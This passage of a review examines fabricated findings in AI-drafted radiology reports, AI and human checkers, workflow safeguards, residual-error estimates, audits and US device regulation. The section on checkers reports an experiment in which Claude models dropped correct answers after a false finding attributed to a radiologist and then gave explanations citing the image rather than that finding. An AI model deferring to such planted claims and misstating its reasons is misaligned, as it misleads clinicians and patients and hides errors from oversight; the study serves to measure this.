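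Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, matching the radiologist's verdict on 69.3% of 274 proposed corrections when it received 20 slices of each scan. Its results on the real corrections imply that it rejected about 89 of the 121 false ones (74%), whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only about 14. But Gemini 3 Pro also failed to agree fully with at least 31 of the 132 corrections that were right (23%). Giving it 50 slices did not improve its accuracy. At those rates, a reviewer model would catch most fabrications but also question many true statements, and that many false alarms can cancel much of a checker's benefit.

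### Shared blind spots

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a generator fabricates 100 findings, half of them prompted by misleading shadows and half by nothing in the image. A checker might miss 30 of the shadow-prompted findings and two of the others. It would catch 68% overall, but 30 of the 32 it missed would be shadow-prompted findings that also look real to a radiologist. Testing the checker on random fabrications would not reveal this weakness.

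Generators and checkers are often trained on the same public image collections, with labels taken from radiologists' reports. If those radiologists tended to overlook or over-report a finding, both models could learn to do the same. Some checks are even less independent. In the DSE experiment, GPT-4o sorted its own answers into groups. CLEAR has the drafting model reread the image and uses MAIRA-2, another report generator, to find the regions.

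Wang and Li found that combining the outputs of their six models cut fabrications by up to 84.8% but increased omissions. Many of the fabrications therefore can't have been common to all six models. The fabrications most likely to remain after a vote are those that several models make, such as the common findings that these models tended to over-report.

A checker, like a generator, can fail by making little use of the image. In an early version of their test, Cheng and colleagues inserted errors into the text of reports and found that a model could score well without image data. They redesigned the test so that every report appeared once with matching scores and once with conflicting ones, which limits a checker that reads only the report to 50%. Most research on error detection lacks such a safeguard. *CorBenchX* (2025), a collection of chest X-ray reports with planted errors, notes that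 earlier studies mostly used small, hand-made sets of errors and that few of the methods used the image.

### When the checker learns what someone else found

Some developers are building imaging agents, which are language models that can use other software and combine the results. Such an agent could check a draft, but only if it can reject a false finding from elsewhere. In August 2026, Roy and colleagues tested this ability in four of Anthropic's Claude models, using 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images.

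Each model first answered from the image alone. The researchers then supplied a false finding, either as the output of an image analysis tool that the model could call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

| Model | Correct at first | Switched to the wrong answer, tool result | Switched to the wrong answer, "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
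| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The newer models resisted a false tool result much better than a false statement from a supposed radiologist. The way the findings were delivered, rather than the word "radiologist", may explain the difference. The tool result arrived as structured data and only if the model asked for it, while the radiologist's finding arrived as ordinary text that the model could not avoid. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases and switched in three of those eight. Roy and colleagues do not claim to have separated the effect of the source from that of the delivery. With 13 to 18 cases per model, the exact rates are also uncertain.

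Whatever the cause, this result matters for how a checker is set up. An AI draft reaches the checker as ordinary prose, much like the radiologist's sentence in this experiment. Once a radiologist has edited and signed the draft, it also carries a radiologist's name. A checker that accepts findings presented this way would approve the fabrications it was meant to catch.

The models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Almost none mentioned a conflict with the new finding, and most cited the image as the reason for the wrong answer, according to another language model that labelled them. In one case Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally curved, then reported that the curve was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Telling the models to check the tool's findings against the image reduced Haiku 4.5's errors from 15 of 18 to nine, but the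 researchers did not try that instruction with the radiologist's statement.

These models read the image before they saw the draft and still changed their answers, so asking a checker to read the image first is not enough. The software would also have to store the first reading where the model cannot revise it and show the radiologist any difference between that reading and the draft.

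## Which changes to the reading workflow help?

Hospitals can change when the radiologist sees the AI draft, how it looks on the screen and who else checks it. In experiments, some changes of this kind made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but the effects were mostly small or uncertain. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these changes helps radiologists remove fabricated findings from AI drafts.

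| Change | How it should help | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion first | The radiologist has a judgement to set against the draft | AI flags and suggested categories |
| Heatmap or box | The radiologist can check the area behind a finding | AI diagnoses and categories |
| Confidence level | Doubtful findings get more attention | AI diagnoses and categories |
| Highlighted abnormal findings | They stand out from routine text | Simulated drafts, with no unhighlighted version for comparison |
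| Shorter draft | There is less to check | No direct test known |
| Training | The radiologist expects errors | Warning videos, followed by AI categories |
| Second reader | Another person may catch what the first missed | Screening mammograms and CT scans |
| Limit on pace | The radiologist has time to look | No direct test known |

### Forming an opinion before seeing the draft

Reporting software could hide the draft until the radiologist has looked at the image and recorded a first opinion. A radiologist who has just noted that the right lung looks normal should find it easier to reject a fabricated "small right pneumothorax" in the draft.

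Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. The radiologists decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, while the other eight gave their own answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them. A red triangle marked every finding the AI rated at least 60% likely.

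| Measure | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that readers marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| False positives when the AI was wrong* | 41% | 36% |
| False positives when the AI was right* | 4% | 6% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected little disagreement between radiologists.

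Readers who answered before seeing the AI's results followed the AI less often. But the five-point gap in false positives when the AI was wrong is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. These readers also largely ignored the AI's results once they saw them, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. A radiologist who treated a draft that way would reject more fabrications, but might also ignore a real rib fracture they had overlooked.

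In Filippo Pesapane's mammography experiment in Milan, reading the images before seeing the AI's category made almost no difference. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the radiologists followed the deliberately altered categories about a third of the time in either order. They may have changed their minds so much more readily than the veterinary radiologists because they had only one category to reconsider instead of 33 answers, and the AI's suggestion was only one step away from their own.

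Other people who answer before seeing the AI's answer also give up correct answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback (9.6 points among students). In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI's results. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but a similar share said they trusted the AI more than themselves. Only noticing a missed finding is a good reason to change a report. A hospital could ask radiologists to mark on the image any finding they adopt from the draft, though nobody seems to have tested this.

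It is unclear whether answering before seeing the AI's output takes longer. Answering first took the veterinary radiologists no longer, but individual speeds varied widely. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of lung nodules on CT. Compared with reading without AI, consulting it afterwards added about 78 seconds per case, while seeing it from the start saved about 11. Neither result was statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the second was from 499 seconds saved to 476 added. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, says that in several studies seeing the AI's marks from the start was faster, with minimally worse performance.

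A more radical option is to give the AI and the radiologist separate tasks. In one model described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, the AI prepares the clinical background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist wouldn't see a misleading AI description of the image, but would have to write the report without an AI draft.

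### Heatmaps and boxes

Developers often try to help clinicians check an AI's advice by showing which part of the image the AI relied on. A heatmap colours the areas that most influenced the result, and a box surrounds the suspected abnormality.

The most encouraging results come from Milan, where radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when heatmaps accompanied the AI's categories. The least experienced radiologists improved most. Their rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when they saw the AI's category first.

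Other experiments found less benefit. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes one by Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which 220 doctors, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the abnormality (a "local" explanation), and others saw a similar image from an earlier case (a "global" one). When the advice was right, the doctors' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Boxes would raise average accuracy at any plausible error rate, but there was no sign that they helped doctors catch errors. Doctors who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was correct.

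Of the experiments on explanations, this one is the most similar to editing a draft, because the doctors could accept, modify or reject the AI's text. They had also opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, so looking at the image first without recording an opinion evidently gave them little protection.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from a chest X-ray and clinical details whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A deliberately biased AI model reduced this to 61.7%. Adding image-based explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a gain that could be due to chance.

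In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) analysed five radiologists' decisions on 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers created the "AI" results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. In one session, a box surrounded any area marked abnormal in the "AI" results.

| Experiment | Explanation | Errors without it, when the AI was wrong | Errors with it, when the AI was wrong |
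|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, AI shown first | Heatmap | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Milan, AI shown second | Heatmap | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Image-based explanation | 38.3% | 36.1% |
| Prinster and colleagues | Box instead of a similar image | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, missed cancers | Box | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms | Box | 86.0% | 80.5% |

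Only the Milan results and the drop in missed cancers in Bernstein's experiment show a statistically significant benefit. In both studies, the session with heatmaps or boxes came last, so readers may have improved partly because they had seen the same images before. The drop in missed cancers also amounts to two or three decisions by five radiologists on four X-rays. The reduction in false alarms, which matters more for fabricated findings, was not statistically significant.

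Another problem with the Milan study is that the researchers altered the AI's category but not its analysis of the image. If the heatmaps still came from the original analysis, they would have highlighted the real evidence and helped readers spot the altered category. But when a model makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap will probably reflect the same mistake.

A larger experiment found no significant benefit from heatmaps. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms, with or without heatmaps and details of what had influenced the AI. Overall, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In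 one of these, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain MRI from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested marks on the image but gave doctors only correct advice, so it can't show whether the marks help them catch errors.

### Confidence levels

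A draft usually states a finding the same way whether the model's confidence in it was high or low. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Thomas Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias.

The dog X-ray results show why giving a finding's likelihood as a number might be better than stating the finding plainly. Readers who saw the AI's results at once marked a finding as present 20% of the time when the AI rated it 55–59% likely, and 48% of the time when the AI rated it 60–65% likely. The ratings were close, but findings in the higher range had a red triangle. A sentence such as "small right pneumothorax" probably influences readers in the same way as the triangle. However, these readers could also see the AI's percentages, so showing a number does not remove a flag's influence.

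In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, showing radiologists a heatmap with the AI's certainty level improved their accuracy on suspicious breast lesions by 2.8%, while a heatmap alone did not help. The AI's certainty was also the strongest influence on whether they changed their diagnosis. Showing certainty is useful if it is justified, but it could make a fabricated finding more persuasive when the AI reports high certainty.

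In a 2026 study by Jiyoung Song's team, ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases. AuntMinnie reports that higher model confidence and greater reader expertise were each associated with better use of the model's advice, with odds ratios of 3.82 and 2.06 (a ratio of 1 would mean no association). But well-written reasons made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 1.71. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, accompanied by reasons that scored four out of five for quality.

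Showing the AI's confidence probably helped in that study because confident suggestions were more often right. But a model could also give a high score to a finding it fabricated because the wording is common in reports. Before showing percentages, a hospital would need to check that findings labelled "90%" are correct about 90% of the time in its own patients, and recheck this after every software update.

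### Changing the draft itself

Software can highlight the lines that assert an abnormality, as it did in Acosta and colleagues' experiment with simulated drafts. Every draft had this highlighting, so the experiment didn't test whether it helped. Highlighting may make readers pay less attention to the other lines.

Linking each sentence to the relevant part of the image could make checking faster. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes software that shows whether each statement came from a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or the radiologist, and flags unsupported claims. The software would also draft the impression from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that have evidence attached. If it required confirmation, a fabricated pneumothorax could not reach the impression until someone had checked it. The paper does not test this design with readers.

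The nearest evidence on such links comes from interviews about AI for cancer staging. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, explanations tied to individual lesions let readers check the lesions and spot local errors, but a different explanation, which resembled clinical reasoning, inspired the most trust. A hospital that chose a display by asking radiologists which they trusted might therefore pick one that is worse for catching errors.

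Shorter drafts would leave radiologists more time to look at the image. MedGemma's median report is 275 words long, which takes 69 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. The radiologists in Hong's first experiment finished a chest X-ray in under 20 seconds with a draft, enough time to read at most about 80 words if they never looked at the image. AI marks can slow readers too. AuntMinnie reports that in the eye-tracking experiment on mammograms, readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, although the cases with more marks may also have been harder.

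The easiest way to shorten a draft is to remove the normal findings. But the referring doctor may need to know that there is no pneumothorax, and a radiologist who has to add that line loses some of the time the draft saved. The extra work could be worthwhile, because writing "no rib fracture" requires the radiologist to at least think about the ribs.

### Training and feedback

General warnings about AI don't seem to be enough. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed groups of radiologists a video on the pitfalls of AI, its benefits, or both. None of the videos made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors.

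Practice with real mistakes might work better. Pesapane's team recommends training on common AI failures and teaching from cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. For AI-drafted reports, that could mean showing radiologists the fabrications their hospital's model produces most often and telling them which ones they missed. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence on cognitive bias in AI-assisted breast imaging is limited.

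The evidence for ordinary expertise is stronger, and includes Song's study. A hospital can't create that expertise with a short course, but it can decide who signs drafts. Giving drafts mainly to junior staff because the drafts save them the most work would be risky.

Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions, but Bernstein and colleagues' results show how this could backfire. The radiologists followed up 86.0% of the AI's false alarms when they believed the patient's file would include its result, compared with 80.5% when they believed the result would be deleted. The difference is about two decisions in 40, and no real patient or lawsuit was involved, but it still suggests that a permanent record can make a radiologist reluctant to disagree with the AI. Deleting drafts would create another problem, because the hospital could no longer find out which fabrications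 its radiologists had removed.

### A second reader

A second radiologist can catch errors the first missed, as long as they don't start from the same text. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, radiologists checked lung nodules that radiographers had already marked on 369 screening CT scans, then looked for more. Their average sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, and reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, but false detections also rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Human suggestions therefore had much the same benefits and false findings as AI suggestions. A second reader meant to catch fabrications should see the image before seeing either the draft or the signed report.

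Independent reading takes a lot of radiologists' time. Diagnostic Imaging (2023) describes a Swedish breast screening study that compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI. For 100,000 women, replacing the second radiologist would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions, in which staff review disputed cases. Even if each discussion took five times as long as a reading, the extra work would equal fewer than 8,000 readings. Although AI had a higher rate of alarms, the discussions also kept the number of women called back from rising.

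Hospitals could send only disputed drafts to a second radiologist, who would then never see a fabricated pneumothorax that the first radiologist had accepted. This arrangement works only if the software stores the first radiologist's opinion before showing them the draft, or if a separate automated check flags the draft.

### Whether the time saving survives

Hospitals adopt drafts largely to save time, and most of these safeguards use up some of the time saved. In the Illinois system, drafts saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray, or about 49 minutes for a radiologist who reports 100 a day. If recording a first opinion took 10 seconds, and one report in ten went to a second radiologist for 160 seconds, the two steps would take 17 and 27 minutes. The department would then save about five minutes per 100 X-rays.

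Radiologists are likely to follow extra steps less carefully over time, because a manager can see the lost minutes immediately but an uncaught fabrication doesn't appear in any statistics. If the software hides the draft until the radiologist enters an opinion, a busy radiologist can enter "normal" and move on. Radiologists may also leave optional aids unused. In Rezazade Mehrizi's study, they opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, but looked at the details behind the AI's suggestion for more than two seconds in only 9%.

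A limit on reports per hour would protect some checking time and would probably help. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues warn that time pressure is likely to compound the errors caused by automation bias. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's study were more accurate on cases that took them longer than average. But time alone didn't protect them from false positives. They spent an average of 89 seconds on decisions in which they resisted wrong advice, and 113 seconds on those in which they followed the AI in rating a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, apparently hesitating before they gave in.

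Requiring a first opinion only for dangerous findings, such as a pneumothorax, would save time, but it would lose most of the benefit of reading first if radiologists respond to AI drafts as readers responded to AI flags on the dog X-rays. When the AI flagged a critical finding, those readers agreed 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they had answered first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

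## How many fabricated findings would reach the final report?

The residual rate is the share of final reports that still contain a fabricated finding after all checks. Without direct measurements, any estimate depends on assumptions, and the main ones used here give a range of 0.4% to 2.75%. A hospital could replace these assumptions with its own data, but it would have to audit several thousand reports to distinguish a residual rate of 1% from one of 2%.

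### A worked estimate

Suppose a hospital's software drafts 10,000 reports. Every input below is an assumption. The last column gives the nearest published figure, usually from a different task.

| Input | Assumed value | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a fabricated finding (one each) | 5% | 0.3% to more than 95% |
| Fabrications that a good checker removes | 80% | Radiologists in *RadMatch* logged roughly 70–87% of planted errors |
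| Fabrications that a poor checker removes | 45% | Very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were right 45.5% of the time when the AI was wrong |
| Fabrications that software flags | 60% | Gemini 3 Pro rejected about 74% of false corrections to CT reports |
| Clean drafts that software leaves unflagged | 90% | Gemini 3 Pro fully accepted at most 77% of true corrections |

With these inputs, 500 drafts contain a fabricated finding. A good checker misses 100 of these, leaving fabricated findings in 1% of final reports. A poor checker misses 275, or 2.75% of final reports.

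Radiologists also report things that aren't there when they work without AI. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013), a panel of academic radiologists reviewed more than 12,600 interpretations by 42 colleagues and found overcalls in 1–2% of the reports. A residual rate of 1% would be at the low end of that range, and 2.75% would be above it. The two kinds of error would partly add up, because radiologists who edit drafts can still make false calls of their own.

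Much better checking may be possible for some findings. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI services wrongly reported bleeding on 293 brain CT scans. Radiologists who could see the AI's results wrongly reported it on only four, so they rejected at least 289 of the false findings, or almost 99%. At that rate, only about seven of the 500 fabrications would remain. But these radiologists had to answer only one yes-or-no question, which they got right more than 99% of the time, and checking a full draft is harder.

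### When both checks miss the same cases

Suppose the good checker also uses the software and removes every fabrication it flags. If the software's misses are independent of the radiologist's, it flags 60 of the 100 fabrications that the radiologist overlooked, and 40 remain. If both miss the same hard cases, all 100 remain.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a formula for this, which they developed for software that marks possible cancers on mammograms:

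share missed by both = reader's miss rate × software's miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when fabrications that are hard for the radiologist to reject also tend to be hard for the software. Suppose that 400 of the 500 fabrications are easy to reject and 100, prompted by misleading shadows, are hard. The radiologist misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and the software misses 30% and 80%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 40%, but both miss the same 12 easy fabrications and 48 hard ones, so 60 remain instead of 40. The extra 20 equal the covariance, 0.04, multiplied by the 500 fabrications.

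The formula also shows where better software would help most. In an example from Strigini and colleagues, readers using the software missed 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases by 90% lowered this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases, which were one in ten, lowered it to 17.1%.

In practice, radiologists and AI can miss the same fractures. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, compared radiologists' reports with an AI tool on X-rays of 197 broken hips. The radiologists missed 15 fractures outright, including the only two that the AI missed. If the misses were independent, we would expect about 0.15 fractures to be missed by both. Two cases are too few to measure the dependence, and the AI was still a great help because it missed so few fractures. The radiologists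 and the AI did not call any of the same fractures doubtful.

Two AI models can share mistakes as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. These were text questions, so the overlap on medical images could be larger or smaller. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that software from a different company will make different mistakes.

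### Three false alarms for every real one

At 90% specificity, the software flags 950 of the 9,500 clean drafts, along with 300 of the 500 that contain a fabrication, so only 24% of its 1,250 alarms are correct. If it checks the reports after the good checker has edited them, at most about 60 of some 1,050 alarms are correct, or fewer than 6%. The share would be just as low if the drafting model improved until only 1% of its drafts contained a fabrication.

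A radiologist who has just dismissed three false alarms has some reason to doubt the fourth. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly and less often. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of collision warnings, cites simulator experiments in which drivers were about equally likely to obey warnings despite different false-alarm rates.

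Radiologists have long had to discard most of what detection software marks. In a mammography study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, they rejected 97.4% of the marks. Most of those rejections must have been right, but readers who routinely reject marks also reject some correct ones. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks (17%), 25 of them on nodules that were hard to see. If radiologists dismissed 17% of the correct flags in the worked example, about 50 fabrications would remain instead of 40.

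Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, describe software that checked signed reports at two Dutch hospitals for missed findings rather than fabricated ones. It flagged 5,289 of 25,104 reports. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed the flags in under five hours, about three seconds each, and judged 47 to be clinically relevant. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these, or one for every 151 flags. Three seconds may be enough to dismiss an obvious mistake by the software, but nobody at the hospitals checked the 5,242 flags that the first reviewer rejected for real errors.

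### Changing the inputs

The whole estimate fits in one line:

fabrications left = drafts × share with a fabrication × share the radiologist misses × (1 − share of those misses that the software corrects)

The last share is 60% if the checks are independent and the radiologist acts on every correct flag. It can fall to zero if the checks miss the same cases.

| Drafts with a fabrication | Radiologist removes | Left without software | Left with software, independent misses | Left with software, greatest possible overlap |
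|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| 5% | 95% | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| 5% | 80% | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 5% | 45% | 275 | 110 | 200 |
| 20% | 80% | 400 | 160 | 400 |
| 20% | 45% | 1,100 | 440 | 800 |

*Counts per 10,000 drafts. All inputs are assumptions.*

Software can change how carefully the radiologist reads, so the rows are not independent choices. If a good checker became a poor one by treating unflagged drafts as safe, 110 fabrications would remain even with independent misses, more than the 100 that a good checker leaves without any software. Strigini and colleagues warn of this kind of adaptation, but also think readers could learn to spot the software's failures.

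### What an audit can show

A hospital could estimate its residual rate by having other radiologists compare a random sample of final reports with the images. If they found no fabrications in 300 reports, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3/*n* when no events are found in *n* cases. Using the rule here assumes that the radiologists catch every fabrication. If they catch only 80%, the limit for 300 reports rises from 1% to 1.25%.

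Comparing two periods, or reports with and without drafts, takes many more cases. For two true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate sample size is:

reports per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives the audit 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level. To tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%, the hospital needs about 2,300 reports in each group. If each report took 160 seconds to review, about as long as the Illinois radiologists spent documenting an X-ray with a draft, reviewing both groups would take more than 200 hours.

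Even if the blinded reviewers in Illinois had found no fabrications in the 400 reports written with AI drafts, the true rate could have been as high as 0.75%. With 400 reports in each group, a review has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, and an 80% chance only if the rate rises to about 4%. Huang and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference in quality ratings, not in rare errors. The design was otherwise well suited to finding fabrications. The reviewers interpreted each X-ray themselves before rating the report and had the patient's earlier X-rays, so they could have caught invented comparisons.

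Auditors also raise false alarms. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, simulated reviews by radiologists who sometimes made errors. A single review per case typically overstated a true error rate of 17% by 9.4 percentage points, and a true rate of serious errors of 3% by 2.25 points. If auditors caught 80% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 1% of clean reports, true fabrication rates of 1% and 2% would appear as 1.8% and 2.6%, and telling them apart would take about 5,400 reports per group.

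Äijö and colleagues propose having three radiologists review a subset of 300 cases, using their disagreements to estimate how often reviewers are wrong, and correcting the single reviews accordingly. In their simulation, this nearly eliminated the overstatement. But the simulated reviewers had fixed error probabilities for each grade of disease, so the results don't show how well the method works when a misleading shadow leads every reviewer to make the same mistake.

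An audit can save time by skipping reports that assert no abnormality, device, measurement or change, because these cannot contain a fabricated finding. Topff and colleagues' software classed 70% of the chest X-ray reports at one hospital and 51% at the other as normal. If half the reports could be skipped, fabrication rates of 1% and 2% would become 2% and 4% among the rest, and about 1,140 reports per group would be enough to tell them apart.

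### Data that hospitals already collect

| Source | What it records | Fabrications it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Routine peer review | Disagreements that a colleague is willing to record | Those that also convince the reviewer, and invented comparisons if nobody checks the archive |
| Addenda (notes added after signing) | Errors that someone noticed later | Those that nobody has reason to question, such as an old scar |
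| Logs of draft edits | What radiologists changed | All those left in the final report |
| Later CT or pathology | Findings that further tests could confirm or refute | Those that nobody follows up, or that might have cleared up before the test |

Routine peer review appears to undercount errors. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* found discrepancies in 0.7% of cases, while other practices using RADPEER had reported 2.9% to 4.4%. In RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review*, the radiologist Broder says her department's 1% rate could not have been accurate, because colleagues avoided submitting poor scores. Merritt and Baram-Clothier found error rates up to ten times those from internal RADPEER reviews.

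Many American practices have therefore replaced scoring with "peer learning", in which radiologists volunteer cases for discussion. Peer learning reveals more errors but can't provide an error rate. According to ARRS's *Electronic Peer Learning Tool Shown to Outperform Traditional Peer Review* (2018), a peer-learning tool at one hospital led to a follow-up alert in 50% of its cases, while scored reviews found a notable discrepancy in 0.53%. Neither figure estimates how many of the hospital's reports were wrong.

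Addenda are rarer still. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* searched databases of 13 million radiology reports and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with addenda from January 2015 to March 2021. A fabricated "unchanged" probably won't prompt an addendum, though a fabricated pneumothorax may well do so when the clinical team examines the patient.

Later scans are more objective, but doctors don't order them at random. In Salzmann and colleagues' study, 116 of the 197 patients with a fracture had a CT scan on the same day, compared with 62 of the 197 controls. Later scans are best for catching fabrications that trigger more tests, such as a fabricated lung nodule, which is likely to lead to a CT scan that exposes it. They are poor for catching a false statement that a real nodule has not grown.

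### Monitoring a drafting tool

Edit logs are the easiest way to monitor a drafting tool from day to day, and the Illinois system already stores every draft and final report. But counting changed words is not enough, because changing a single word can reverse a finding. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, tracked the changes to 78,625 reports drafted by residents. X-ray reports changed by an average of only 0.2 words, and the words changed most often across all reports were "right", "left", "one" and "none". *Evaluation of radiology residents’ reporting skills using large language models* instead sorts edits by meaning, with a separate category for deleted findings. That category also includes findings that a senior radiologist removed as unimportant, so someone would still have to check which deletions were fabrications.

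Even a perfect count of the fabrications radiologists delete doesn't show how many remain in final reports. Suppose the count falls from 400 to 225 per 10,000 drafts. The model may have improved, with fabrications in 2.8% of drafts instead of 5%, while radiologists still remove 80% of them. Or the model may still fabricate findings in 5% of drafts, and radiologists may now remove only 45%. The residual rate would be about 0.6% in the first case and 2.75% in the second. Only an audit of final reports can distinguish the two, so a hospital needs both the count and the audit, and needs to repeat the audit after a software update.

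The total number of fabrications can be estimated by comparing the radiologist's deletions with the software's flags, but only if the radiologist hasn't seen the flags and the two checks miss cases independently. If the radiologist catches 400 fabrications, the software catches 300 and 240 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400 × 300 / 240, or 500. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both checks miss the same hard cases. Suppose there are 500 fabrications and the software misses all 100 that the radiologist misses. All 300 of the software's catches are then also on the radiologist's list, so the estimated total is 400. That suggests none remain, when 100 are still in the final reports.

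## What do regulators require, and who is liable?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, software that drafts a report from a medical image is a medical device, and its maker must comply with medical device law before selling it. Regulators and radiology colleges expect a qualified person to check the drafts. None of the rules described here sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch, and hardly any require evidence that reviewers catch them. As of early December 2026, the US regulator does not appear to have authorised any software that drafts reports from images.

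### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The agency explains the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised in January. To escape regulation, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
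2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms or a written radiology report.
3. It supports or recommends a decision by a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

An image-to-text drafting tool fails the first condition, even if a radiologist checks its output carefully. A tool that works only from the radiologist's words can meet all four conditions. The January revision mainly helps tools of this kind. The 2022 version excluded software that gave one diagnosis instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

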